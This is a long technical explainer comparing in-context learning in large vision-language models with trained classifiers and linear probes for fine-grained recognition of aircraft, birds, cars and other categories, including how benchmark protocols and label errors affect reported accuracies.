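# Can in-context learning in large vision-language models replace dataset-specific training for fine-grained recognition?

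## What are fine-grained recognition, dataset-specific training and in-context learning?

Fine-grained recognition means identifying which of many similar subcategories an image shows, such as the variant of an airliner, the species of a bird or the breed of a dog. For most of the field's history, researchers have relied on dataset-specific training, which fits a classifier to labelled images of the exact categories they want to tell apart. Large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, offer an alternative. Their general training already covers the names of many aircraft, birds and dogs. In-context learning adds a few labelled photographs to the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged.

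### Naming the variant of an airliner

People and almost any image model can easily recognise a Boeing 737 in a photograph as an aeroplane. Telling whether it is a 737-300 or a 737-400 is much harder. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013), in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, point out that the 737's -200, -300 and -400 variants differ mostly in length, which is difficult to estimate from a single photograph. Counting the windows may be the best method. The aircraft's colours are the most eye-catching feature, but they don't help because different airlines paint the same variant differently. Two 737-300s can easily look less alike than a 737-300 and a 737-400 from one fleet.

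*Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, a survey by Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), describes the general difficulty of fine-grained recognition as small variation between classes combined with large variation within each class. Ordinary image recognition has the opposite structure, since birds differ more from fruit than from one another. Variation within a class has different causes in different domains. Aircraft are rigid, but petals bend and curl. Nilsback and Zisserman found in *Automated flower classification over a large number of classes* that colour separates some flowers well but is poor evidence for snapdragons, which come in many colours. Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues observed in *Cats and Dogs* that these animals change shape whenever they move, while two breeds may differ only in a few subtle physical details.

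Some aircraft are much harder to identify than others. The 2013 baseline of Maji and colleagues identified 94.1% of Eurofighter Typhoons but 6.1% of 737-300s. The accuracy of LVLMs drops similarly as the categories get finer. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested InternVL3, an openly available LVLM, on bird photographs at several levels of the biological hierarchy. On multiple-choice questions, it picked the right class (bird as opposed to insect, for example) 99.76% of the time and the right genus 90.75% of the time. When the options were species of the same genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross, accuracy fell to 61.18%. On true/false questions at that level, it scored 62.48%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

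Sometimes only the fine-grained name is useful. In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) give the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. However much a model has learned about the toxicity of the destroying angel, that knowledge is useless if the model mistakes the mushroom in the picture for a white button mushroom.

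### The standard datasets

Most research on the subject uses the same few public datasets. The table gives each dataset's size and number of labelled training images per class.

| Dataset | What the classes are | Classes | Images | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | make, model and year | 196 | 16,185 | about 42 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft variants | 100 | 10,000 | 33 or 34, and as many for validation |
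| Oxford Flowers | flowers common in the United Kingdom | 102 | 8,189 | 10, and 10 for validation |
| CUB-200-2011 | bird species | 200 | 11,788 | about 30 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 25 dog and 12 cat breeds | 37 | 7,349 | about 50, and 50 for validation |
| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 101,000 | 750 |
| iNaturalist 2017 | plants and animals | 5,089 | 857,877 | uneven; about 169 images per class over all splits |
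| iNaturalist 2021 | plants and animals | 10,000 | 3,286,843 | about 329 images per class over all splits |

Two of the class counts differ from those in the original papers. *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Krause, Stark and colleagues, 2013) described 197 types of car, and Nilsback and Zisserman described 103 types of flower. The released versions have 196 and 102, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and these are the numbers generally used. FGVC-Aircraft also has coarser labels for 70 families (all the 737s belong to one family) and 30 manufacturers, so an accuracy on this dataset is hard to interpret without knowing which level of label was used.

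How these datasets were built affects what a score on them means. Krause and colleagues began with a website's list of all car types made since 1990 and removed types that looked the same. Maji and colleagues likewise merged aircraft models that they could not tell apart by eye, so their class "737-700" covers 87 distinct models. In principle, then, the outside of the object is enough to identify its class. The labels on individual images are less certain. In *Food-101*, Bossard, Guillaumin and Van Gool (2014) deliberately left errors in the training images and checked only the test images by hand.

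Most of the datasets are also weighted towards things that people often photograph. Maji and colleagues started with about 70,000 pictures of thousands of aircraft models, taken by ten aircraft photographers, and kept the 100 most frequent variants. Some rarer models had only a dozen pictures. The flowers are common British ones, and the birds in CUB are mostly North American, according to TensorFlow. Training data from the web is likely to include these categories. The large iNaturalist sets are closer to what a working naturalist encounters. Wei and colleagues describe the 2017 edition as long-tailed, meaning that many of its classes have few images each. An LVLM could do very well on cars and pets and still fail on most of the species in iNaturalist.

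### Three kinds of system

A conventional classifier is a function f(x; θ) that takes an image x and uses adjustable weights θ to return a score for each class on a fixed list. For the aircraft variants, it returns 100 scores, which it usually turns into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts θ on labelled images to minimise the average loss, which measures how far the output is from the true label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. The loss is about 0.1 when the right variant gets a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gets 0.1, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

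Researchers rarely start from random weights. In a typical recent example, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small network already trained on the general image collection ImageNet, and trains it further on aircraft images with cross-entropy. The network reached 92.2% accuracy, but this was for classifying the 70 families, not the 100 variants. A linear probe takes less computation because it trains only a linear classifier on top of a frozen vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a vector of numbers. Both methods count as dataset-specific training because they fit weights to labelled images of the target classes.

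Such a classifier identifies each class by an arbitrary number and makes no use of its name. "737-300" might be output number 12, and the classifier learns to link that output to the aircraft's appearance only from the labelled images. Adding a new variant requires new images and more training.

A contrastive model works with the names themselves. The best-known example is CLIP, whose developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training moves the vector of an image close to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph v, a user writes down the list S of possible classes, usually in a phrase such as "A photo of a Boeing 737-300", and the model encodes each phrase. Let f(v) be the vector of the image and g(s) the vector of the text for class s. The predicted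 class is

ŝ = the class s in S for which cos(f(v), g(s)) is largest,

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|), the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the photograph scored 0.31 with "737-300", 0.30 with "737-400" and 0.12 with "Spitfire", the answer would be 737-300, by a hair. Adding a class takes one more line of text. In this basic form the model cannot do without the list, however, because it generates no text of its own and can only rank what it receives.

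Ghosh and colleagues describe an LVLM as a vision encoder, a language model and a small network that connects them. The vision encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors, and the connector converts these to the format that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then receives the image vectors and the words of the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. Papers also call LVLMs large multimodal models or vision-language models, though some use "vision-language model" for CLIP. Many LVLMs, including the LLaVA series and Molmo, took their vision encoder from CLIP, so they start from the same image vectors as a contrastive model but use a different method to get from those vectors to a name.

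An LVLM can classify an image with or without a list of classes. In the closed-world setting, the user supplies the list and asks the model to choose from it. In the open-world setting, the user gives no list and just asks, for example, what aircraft is in the image. Conventional classifiers work only in the closed-world setting.

An LVLM can also go wrong in more places. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the 2025 study, distinguishes between weak visual representations, a weak link between what is in the image and the right word, and missing knowledge of the category. For the 737-300, the vision encoder may have lost the windows. Or the image vectors may differ between the -300 and the -400, but the language model has never connected that difference with the two names. Labelled examples seem likely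 to help more in the second case, because a labelled photograph supplies the missing connection but cannot restore detail that the encoder has lost.

### Zero-shot use and in-context learning

A model works zero-shot when it answers with no labelled example of the task. A contrastive model gets the photograph and the class names, and an LVLM gets the photograph and a question. The term refers only to what the user supplies, so the model's general training may still have included the classes, or even the test photographs. Caltech (2011) warns on the CUB download page that images in the set overlap with ImageNet, and advises caution with any network trained on pictures from the photo site Flickr.

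In-context learning adds labelled examples to the prompt and does not change the model's weights. In *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, Garosi, Farina and colleagues follow each example image with its label and end the prompt with the query image and a multiple-choice question. Such a prompt with three labelled images could read as follows.

> (photograph of a 737-300) Boeing 737-300
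>
> (photograph of a 737-400) Boeing 737-400
>
> (photograph of a 737-500) Boeing 737-500
>
> (photograph to identify) Which aircraft is this? A: Boeing 737-300, B: Boeing 737-400, C: Boeing 737-500, D: Boeing 737-700

The language model receives all of this as one sequence. The labelled pairs can influence the answer through attention, the mechanism that lets each position in the sequence draw on the positions before it. The model does not retain the examples afterwards, so the next query has to include them again. The correct answer may be an option that no example illustrates, like the 737-700 here, in which case the model has to rely on its general training.

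Each labelled example is a "shot", but the term can be confusing because shots may be counted per class or in total. In work on trained classifiers, "16-shot" normally means 16 labelled images per class. Garosi and colleagues also start with k labelled images per class, here called the support pool. Putting the whole pool in the prompt would take too much memory, so they give the LVLM only k images in total. They use either random examples or retrieved examples, which are the k images in the pool most similar to the query according to a small CLIP model.

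For the aircraft variants at k = 16, this means a pool of 1,600 labelled photographs and a prompt containing 16 of them. Each prompt therefore leaves out at least 84 of the 100 variants. The user still needs all 1,600 labels, because the search for similar images covers the entire pool. On Oxford Flowers, a pool with 16 images per class would contain 1,632 images, more than the 1,020 in the official training split, according to TensorFlow. A "16-shot" LVLM can therefore depend on as many labels as an ordinary trained classifier.

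### What "replace" could mean

Even if an LVLM classifies images from one of these datasets about as accurately as a trained classifier, whether it has replaced dataset-specific training depends on which part of the old procedure is no longer needed.

The strongest claim is that nobody needs labels any more. Zero-shot use would be enough, and the user would supply at most a list of class names. The saving could be large, because labelling fine-grained classes requires expertise. Maji and colleagues thought aircraft models were hard for anyone but experts to identify, and got their labels from hobbyists. Krause and colleagues had to give their paid annotators a qualification test and example pictures before they could start labelling cars.

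A weaker claim is that an LVLM needs fewer labels. Someone might label four photographs of each aircraft variant, 400 in all, whereas the official training split has about 3,300. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same 400 photographs. If the classifier does just as well, the reduction in labels comes from good general-purpose image vectors, which anyone can use with a linear probe, and not from in-context learning.

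The weakest claim is that in-context learning can remove the need for weight updates while still using all the labelled images. These images go into a support pool, and the model retrieves some of them for each query. This can still be useful, because a new aircraft variant can be added with a few labelled photographs, and the same LVLM can classify both birds and cars. However, every image it classifies requires a longer prompt and therefore more computation.

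LVLMs are not the only systems that can do without weight updates, though. A k-nearest-neighbour vote (k-NN) finds the k labelled images most similar to the query and returns their commonest label, with no language model involved. A cache adapter such as Tip-Adapter keeps the cosine score of a contrastive model and adds a bonus for similarity to stored images. For class s the score becomes

cos(f(v), g(s)) + ω · (the sum of cos(f(v), f(x)) over the stored images x of class s),

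where ω sets how much the stored images count. The k-NN vote is an especially awkward rival for an LVLM with retrieved examples. If most of the photographs that the search returns are of 737-300s, the model can get the answer right by repeating the commonest label in its prompt, without comparing a single window. Garosi and colleagues report k-NN results on the same pools for this reason, and an LVLM that only equals the vote has given the user nothing that the search had not already found.

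## How accurate are classifiers trained on the dataset itself?

On the six smaller standard datasets, the best trained classifiers identify between 93% and 99.7% of the test images correctly. Their training requires labeled images, from 20 per class for flowers to 750 per class for dishes. In-context learning could save this labeling work, but a general model has to come close to these accuracies to replace the trained classifiers.

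### From a pretrained encoder to a classifier

The builder of such a classifier starts with a vision encoder that has already learned from a very large collection of general images. For each photograph, the encoder returns a vector h. The largest version of DINOv3, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels or captions, returns 4,096 numbers. The builder then adds one output per class. The output for class c has its own weights w_c and a constant b_c, and computes the score

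z_c = w_c · h + b_c.

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_c) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. For the 100 aircraft variants, the new layer has 409,700 parameters (100 × 4,096 weights and 100 constants), compared with about seven billion in the encoder.

A linear probe trains only the new layer, so each training image needs to pass through the frozen encoder only once, and the probe is then trained on the stored vectors. For small datasets, *DINOv3* (2025), the paper that introduced the encoder, resizes each image, crops it to the central square (512 × 512 pixels for this encoder) and fits an ordinary logistic regression to the vectors. This takes very little computation, so nearly all of the work is in labelling the images. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fitting a probe to stored vectors took 0.1 seconds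 per dataset on average, with at most 16 images per class.

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights as well as the new layer's. The encoder usually gets smaller updates, so that it keeps what it has already learned. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler, 2026) uses a learning rate ten times lower for the encoder. Training takes hours because every pass over the data runs through the whole network. *Fine-grained Visual Classification with High-temperature Refinement and Background Suppression* (Chou, Kao and Lin, 2023) reports about five hours on one graphics card for 80 passes over CUB's 5,994 training images.

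Fine-tuning the encoder helps most when the target images are unlike those it was trained on. In 2015, *Bilinear CNNs for Fine-grained Visual Recognition* showed that fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet helped much more on aircraft than on birds, which suggests that the aircraft photographs differ more from ImageNet images.

### Methods that pick out the telling parts

Two similar bird species may differ only in the colour of the eye and throat, which fill a tiny part of the photograph. Early methods relied on people to mark these parts by hand. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, a 2014 method trained on hand-marked boxes and body parts reached 75.7% accuracy on birds. Another 2014 method reached 76.4% but also needed a box around the bird in every test image. Later methods learn to find the useful regions from class labels alone.

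He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *TransFG*, offer one of the simplest examples. They start from a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches, turns each into a vector and lets these vectors exchange information through layers of attention. One additional vector, the classification token, collects information from all the patches, and the class scores depend on it alone. TransFG changes what reaches the last layer:

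1. It cuts a 448 × 448 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, moving 12 pixels at a time so that neighbouring patches overlap. This gives 37 rows of 37 patches, or 1,369.
2. In each layer, the attention weights record how much every position draws on every other. Multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers gives an estimate of how much each original patch has contributed to the classification token, including by indirect routes.
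3. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights (12 in the base model). For each head, TransFG selects the one patch with the largest contribution.
4. Only these patches and the classification token enter the last layer.

In an ordinary vision transformer, the last layer mixes the throat patch with hundreds of patches of branches, sky and plumage that look the same in both species. TransFG removes most of these, so the final vector depends more on the places where the species differ. Besides cross-entropy, TransFG uses a second loss that pulls together the final vectors of images of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes if their similarity is above 0.4.

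With the same pretrained encoder, accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.8% on Cars and from 90.3% to 91.7% on CUB, which removes about one in seven of the CUB errors. Chou and colleagues also train the network to give low scores for every class to the regions their method leaves out. Together with two other changes that combine coarse and fine detail, this raised accuracy on CUB from 92.0% to 93.1% with a large encoder, Swin-Large. With the older ResNet-50, the full method raised it by 1.6 points, from 88.2% to 89.8%. Switching from ResNet-50 to Swin-Large without the method added 3.8 points, so the choice of encoder mattered more than the method.

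### The best published accuracies

The table compares the highest accuracies for full fine-tuning with linear-probe accuracies for three recent encoders. PE-core and SigLIP 2 are contrastive models. All the probe results come from the *DINOv3* paper. The fine-tuned result for CUB is from Chou and colleagues, and those for Cars and Food-101 are the best that Yu and colleagues list in their 2026 comparison. For Aircraft, the top result on OpenCodePapers' leaderboard, *fine grained image classification on fgvc*, is 96.42%, from a 2024 method in *Interweaving Insights*. Yu and colleagues' best figure is 95.4%, which the leaderboard dates to 2022.

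| Dataset | Training images per class | Training images in all | Full fine-tuning, % (year) | Probe on PE-core, % | Probe on SigLIP 2, % | Probe on DINOv3, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | about 42 | 8,144 | 97.1 (listed in 2026) | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | about 67 | 6,667 | 96.4 (2024) | 92.0 | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| Oxford Flowers | 20 | 2,040 | – | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
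| CUB | about 30 | 5,994 | 93.1 (2023) | 93.3 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | about 100 | 3,680 | – | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.0 |
| Food-101 | 750 | 75,750 | 98.6 (2021) | 97.8 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

The counts for Aircraft, Flowers and Pets include the official validation images, which researchers commonly add to the training set, as *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) does for its probes. The probe results on birds are somewhat uncertain because *DINOv3* cites the 2010 edition of the dataset, while the fine-tuned result is for the 2011 edition. Flowers and Pets have no fine-tuned entry because recent work on fine-grained methods concentrates on birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. The probes leave little room for improvement on Flowers or Pets.

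A linear probe now matches the best specialised method on birds and is less than one point behind on Cars and Food-101. Fine-tuning methods have made little progress on CUB in recent years. After the 93.1% reported in 2023, *Beyond Frequency* (2025) reported 92.7%, and Venkataramanan and colleagues reported 92.8% using written descriptions of the birds as an additional training signal. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the sampling error of a score near 93% on CUB's 5,794 test images is about 0.3 points, or 17 photographs.

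Fine-tuning may still be useful. He et al. and Venkataramanan et al. used an encoder with about 86 million weights, compared with roughly two billion for PE-core, and fine-tuning the larger encoder might give a higher score than either. Linear probes do well on the other datasets, but Aircraft is a clear exception. The best probe there is 4.4 points behind the leaderboard's top entry, a gap of about 150 of the 3,333 test images. The encoders may not preserve enough of the small differences in length and window count between aircraft.

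Results from smaller encoders also suggest that the choice of encoder matters, especially on Aircraft. *Carve VFM* (2026) fitted linear probes to a version of DINOv3 with 86 million weights. Its accuracy was lower than that of the seven-billion-weight version by 0.7 points on Cars, 1.1 on Pets, 3.2 on CUB and 6.4 on Aircraft. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) used small encoders and images of only 256 × 256 pixels. DINOv3 reached 82.0% on Aircraft and SigLIP 2 reached 62.8%, but the two were almost equal on Food-101, at 94.5% and 94.7%. The large SigLIP 2 in the table, with images twice as wide and high, gets 88.7% on Aircraft. Because linear-probe accuracy on Aircraft varies so much between encoders, a comparison with an LVLM needs to name the encoder.

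Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned LVLMs on the datasets to answer with the class name, reaching accuracies of 95.25% on Food-101, 90.55% on Cars, 85.60% on CUB and 66.19% on Aircraft. Linear classifiers trained on the LVLMs' own image vectors did better on all four, with 91.65% on CUB and 78.88% on Aircraft, so in these experiments generating the name lost some of the information from the encoder. Newer LVLMs may do better, but these fell well short of the specialised classifiers on aircraft, even with full training sets.

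Trained classifiers can be accurate even with thousands of classes. A linear probe on DINOv3 identified 89.8% of the test images in iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species. A shortage of labels is a more serious problem. The best method in *Enhancing Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Low-Data Regime Through Feature Magnitude Regularization* (2024) reached 61.3% accuracy on CUB when trained on 15% of the training images, or four to five per class.

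### What the accuracies leave out

Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong test labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right scores 98%, and one that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes. On ImageNet, the same DINOv3 probe scores 88.4% with the original labels and 90.4% with corrected ones. *FIKA-Bench* (2026), a newer test of fine-grained recognition, criticises the standard datasets for giving labels without evidence that they are correct. Label errors matter most when accuracy is close to 100%. An accuracy of 99.7% on Flowers leaves about 18 errors in 6,149 test images, so a few doubtful labels could decide which of two systems ranks first.

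The score also covers only the classes on the list. Because the softmax probabilities add up to one, a classifier for 100 aircraft variants will give one of those 100 names to any aircraft, including one that entered service last year.

A user could reject low-probability answers, but this works only if the probabilities are reliable. Venkataramanan and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For an ordinary fine-tuned vision transformer, the gap was 5.4 points on CUB, 7.6 on Aircraft and 22.3 on iNaturalist 2021. Their method reduced it to 1.9, 4.3 and 11.3. However, these measurements used test images of the listed classes, so they do not show how confident the classifier would be about an aircraft that is not on the list.

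Finally, the training and test photographs come from the same collection. Maji and colleagues note that the aircraft in FGVC-Aircraft is usually well centred, which lets the task focus on telling variants apart instead of finding the aircraft. A traveller's photograph through a terminal window is likely to be harder to classify. The clearest measurements of how accuracy drops on other photographs are for ImageNet's general categories. In *DINOv3*, a linear probe trained on ImageNet scored 88.4% on the usual test images and 81.4% on ImageNet-V2, a second set of photographs of the same classes. It scored 79.0% on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, and 71.3% on sketches. PE-core had a similar loss, from 89.3% on the usual test images to 80.2% on ObjectNet.

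Accuracy also varies with where a photograph was taken. In a separate test in *DINOv3*, the encoder scored 90.9% on images from the highest income group and 69.6% on those from the lowest, with 90.7% for Europe and 76.7% for Africa. None of these tests involves fine-grained classes, so the drop for aircraft or birds could differ. It could well be larger, because distance and blur hide details such as a row of windows long before they hide an aeroplane's overall shape.

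## How is a model that answers in words scored as a classifier?

A trained classifier can only return one of the dataset's classes, so its answer can be compared directly with the label. An LVLM returns text, so the evaluator has to decide what to give the model as input and which answers count as correct. The same model can score 99% or 43% on the same photographs depending on these choices.

Differences in how models are questioned and scored also explain much of the disagreement between published comparisons. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) contrast two studies from 2024. Zhang and colleagues found LVLMs far less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. They had the models pick from 100 class names or describe the image freely, and searched the free descriptions for the exact class name. Liu and colleagues, who mostly used multiple-choice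 questions with at most 26 options, found newer LVLMs about as good as CLIP or better.

### One car under three protocols

Suppose a photograph in Stanford Cars has the label "Audi S4 Sedan 2012". In a multiple-choice test, the model chooses between the right name and usually three wrong ones, called distractors. If the evaluator draws these at random, they might be a Ford pickup, a Fiat 500 and a Jeep Wrangler, and a model that can recognise a sedan will pick the right answer without knowing anything about Audis. Hard distractors would be the 2007 S4, the S6 and the S5 coupe. A model that recognises an S4 but can't tell the year then has to guess between two options.

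Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which inflates low scores in particular. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses evenly among n options on the rest, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (n·a − 1)/(n − 1).

A score of 62.5% on four options therefore corresponds to knowing half the answers.

In the closed-world protocol, the prompt contains all 196 class names. A trained classifier performs the same task, so this is the fairest basis for comparing the two. Guessing is right only about 0.5% of the time, so correcting for it hardly matters. The model may still give an answer that is not on the list, such as "Audi S4".

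In the open-world protocol, the evaluator asks what car is in the image without listing the classes. For a Stanford Cars image labeled "Audi S4 Sedan 2012", the model might answer "This is a 2012 Audi S4". A string match looks for the complete label inside the answer, so it marks this one wrong because the words are in a different order and "Sedan" is missing. A text encoder can instead turn the answer and all 196 class names into vectors and choose the nearest name, which would probably be the right one. But it will also assign a class to "an Audi sedan", which fits several of the classes, so that answer could be scored as right or wrong by chance.

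### The choice of distractors

Using a contrastive model to pick hard distractors for LVLMs goes back to Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš's *African or European Swallow?* (2024). They considered open questions ill-posed for two reasons. First, the same breed can have several names, such as Keeshond, Dutch Barge Dog and Wolfspitz, and no dataset lists every synonym. Second, the question doesn't specify how detailed the answer should be, and "dog", "Spitz" and "Keeshond" are all correct for the same animal.

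Their benchmark, FOCI, therefore uses four options. For each photograph, a version of CLIP ranks all the class names in the dataset, and the three highest-ranked wrong names are offered alongside the correct one. They chose a version whose image encoder none of the 12 tested LVLMs used, to avoid biasing the options towards one of them. The best model, Idefics-2, scored 80.3% on Cars and 56.2% on Aircraft. LLaVA 1.5, which was popular at the time, scored 46.9% and 34.7%. By the formula above, it could identify about 29% of the cars and 13% of the aircraft without guessing.

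Geigle and colleagues' main finding was that LVLMs did worse than the contrastive models that supplied their vision encoders. They tested three LVLMs and the corresponding CLIP models on the same four options. The LVLMs consistently scored lower, by less than 10 points on man-made objects from ImageNet but by 40 to 50 points on pets. The image vectors evidently contained enough information to tell many of the breeds apart, but the LVLMs failed to turn it into the right name. On ImageNet photographs that CLIP got wrong, the LVLMs' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

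A small training experiment supported this explanation. Captioned ImageNet pictures replaced a quarter of the image-caption pairs used to train the connector between the encoder and the language model. Captions that named the object raised accuracy on the classes in those pictures from 53.7% to 58.8%. Machine-written captions, which often used just the word "dog", raised it to 55.1%. Neither kind of caption helped much with other classes. All of these models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, with language models of at most seven billion weights, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest.

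Kisel and colleagues tested how the choice of distractors affects LVLMs' accuracy on the same 625 ImageNet photographs, one per class. One set of distractors contained class names similar in meaning to the correct one, selected with the text encoder BERT. Another contained the classes that EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, most often confuses with the correct one. The table gives accuracies in percent against the original labels.

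| Model | Random distractors | Similar names | EVA-02's confusions | Full list of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 | 42.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3 | 93.1 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 95.9 | 90.7 | 74.7 |

All four models have nearly identical, almost perfect scores with random distractors, but the best and worst are 32 points apart with the full list. Kisel and colleagues report a drop of 10–15% from random to confusable distractors, although the drop for individual models in the table ranges from 9 to 19 points. Distractors with similar names are weaker because similar names need not belong to similar objects. For "lens cap", the distractors chosen using BERT were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to tell apart from a lens cap in a photograph.

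Even the hardest four-option test is much easier than choosing from the full list of classes. Three distractors can't cover all the classes a model might confuse with the right one, and they come from a different model's mistakes. A multiple-choice score of 90% therefore isn't comparable to a trained classifier's 90% on 196 car classes.

### Answers that are not on the list

Earlier studies avoided long class lists because older LVLMs could not take such long prompts and because models gave answers that were not on the list. Kisel and colleagues put all 1,000 ImageNet names in the prompt and told the models to choose one. InternVL3.5 gave answers outside the list for 0.9% of the images, GPT-4o for 5.3%, Qwen3-VL for 10.5% and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. The fifth model, PaliGemma 2, could not fit the list in its prompt.

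Counting every answer outside the list of class names as wrong is too strict. About a third of GPT-4o's answers outside the list consisted of words from one of the class names, such as a shortened form, and in another 6% it said it did not know. Kisel and colleagues therefore used a text encoder to map each answer outside the list to the nearest class name. For LLaVA-OneVision, 44% of the remapped answers were correct, and its overall accuracy on corrected labels rose from 52.8% to 62.8%. GPT-4o gained only 1.1 points, from 81.3% to 82.4%, because few of its answers were outside the list.

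The same mapping can be used to score free naming, but the result then depends on the text encoder. Qwen3-VL's free answers scored 65.7% with one encoder, and the same answers scored 76.7% with another encoder and the class names placed in phrases such as "a photo of a ...". The higher score was better than the 74.4% the model reached with the full list and remapping. LLaVA-OneVision also did better without the list, but GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 did worse. Kisel and colleagues conclude that earlier studies found free naming inferior partly because they relied on string matching. Their own figures may be slightly too high, since they used the test images to choose the best encoder for each model.

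Accuracy can depend on how images are sent to the model as well as on how its answers are worded. Evaluators often put several images in one request to save money. When Kisel and colleagues grouped ten images of the same class, the models tended to give all ten the same name, and GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels rose from 75.8% to 86.0%. An evaluator whose test set is sorted by class could inflate accuracy this way without noticing. For LLaVA-OneVision, simply sending ten images at a time instead of one cut accuracy from 42.6% to 27.2%.

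### Wrong labels

Mistakes in the test labels also distort comparisons. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn the same mistakes from its training data and be marked correct for repeating them, while an LVLM that gives the true name is marked wrong.

To measure this effect, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 31,250 validation images of 625 ImageNet classes, allowing more than one label per image. About 38% of the images received several labels, and 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. In another 9.6%, the original label was not among the new ones. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of the new labels. The next table compares the five LVLMs with the contrastive model SigLIP 2 and with EVA-02. Each LVLM is shown under its better protocol, either the full list with remapping or free naming. The last two columns cover only images with a single new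 label.

| Model | Original labels, % | Corrected labels, % | Original label confirmed, % | Original label replaced, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | 41.5 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 36.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | 86.1 | 38.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 84.1 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 33.9 |
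| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 96.4 | 26.8 |

All five LVLMs gained between 6 and 11 points from the corrected labels, while EVA-02 gained nothing. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues conclude that noisy labels and flawed protocols account for much of the reported weakness of LVLMs.

That is a fair description of the average over these classes, but more than half of GPT-4o's gap remains. The 16,177 images with a single, confirmed label are a stricter test, because the old and new annotators agree on them. EVA-02 leads GPT-4o by 10.3 points on these images. This comparison slightly favours EVA-02, since it leaves out the images that EVA-02 got wrong because of the old labels. But label errors can't explain why SigLIP 2, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, also leads GPT-4o, by 6.4 points.

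The new labels are not perfect either. Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct when an image has no valid label, so every model is marked correct on 4.3% of the images. Leaving those images out would put GPT-4o at 81.6% and EVA-02 at 89.6%, so this rule barely changes the gap. More worryingly, the annotators rechecked the images whose original labels they had rejected, this time with GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous suggestions. In about half of the cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with the new labels, they adopted its answer or added it to theirs. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than 7.7 points, although seeing GPT-4o's answer could also have swayed the annotators.

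Kisel and colleagues used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o because technical problems kept them from testing GPT-5 reliably. Current models are considerably stronger, so the remaining gap does not measure the performance of today's LVLMs.

### Why the result does not settle the matter for species

Kisel and colleagues left out most of ImageNet's fine-grained wildlife because non-experts can't label it reliably. They kept about 120 dog breeds and the animals that are easy to recognise, and most of the other classes are everyday objects. Their result therefore gives only indirect evidence about cars or aircraft and very little about wild species.

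ImageNet's labels for wild animals are poor. In Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data*, ecologists checked 13,450 validation images from 269 classes of wild animals. They found 12% of the labels wrong and many classes ill-defined or overlapping. Kisel's group plans to relabel all of ImageNet's validation images, but its project page, *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, lists this work as in preparation.

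For now, there is a small separate test on 159 images of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets, which an expert had relabelled for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). More than half of the images originally labelled "weasel" were wrong, and almost all the "black-footed ferrets", an endangered wild species, were domestic ferrets. With the full class list, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.2% on the original labels to 84.3% on the expert's. EVA-02, the trained classifier, rose from 73.6% to 80.5%, so GPT-4o overtook it. SigLIP 2 did better than both, at 91.8%.

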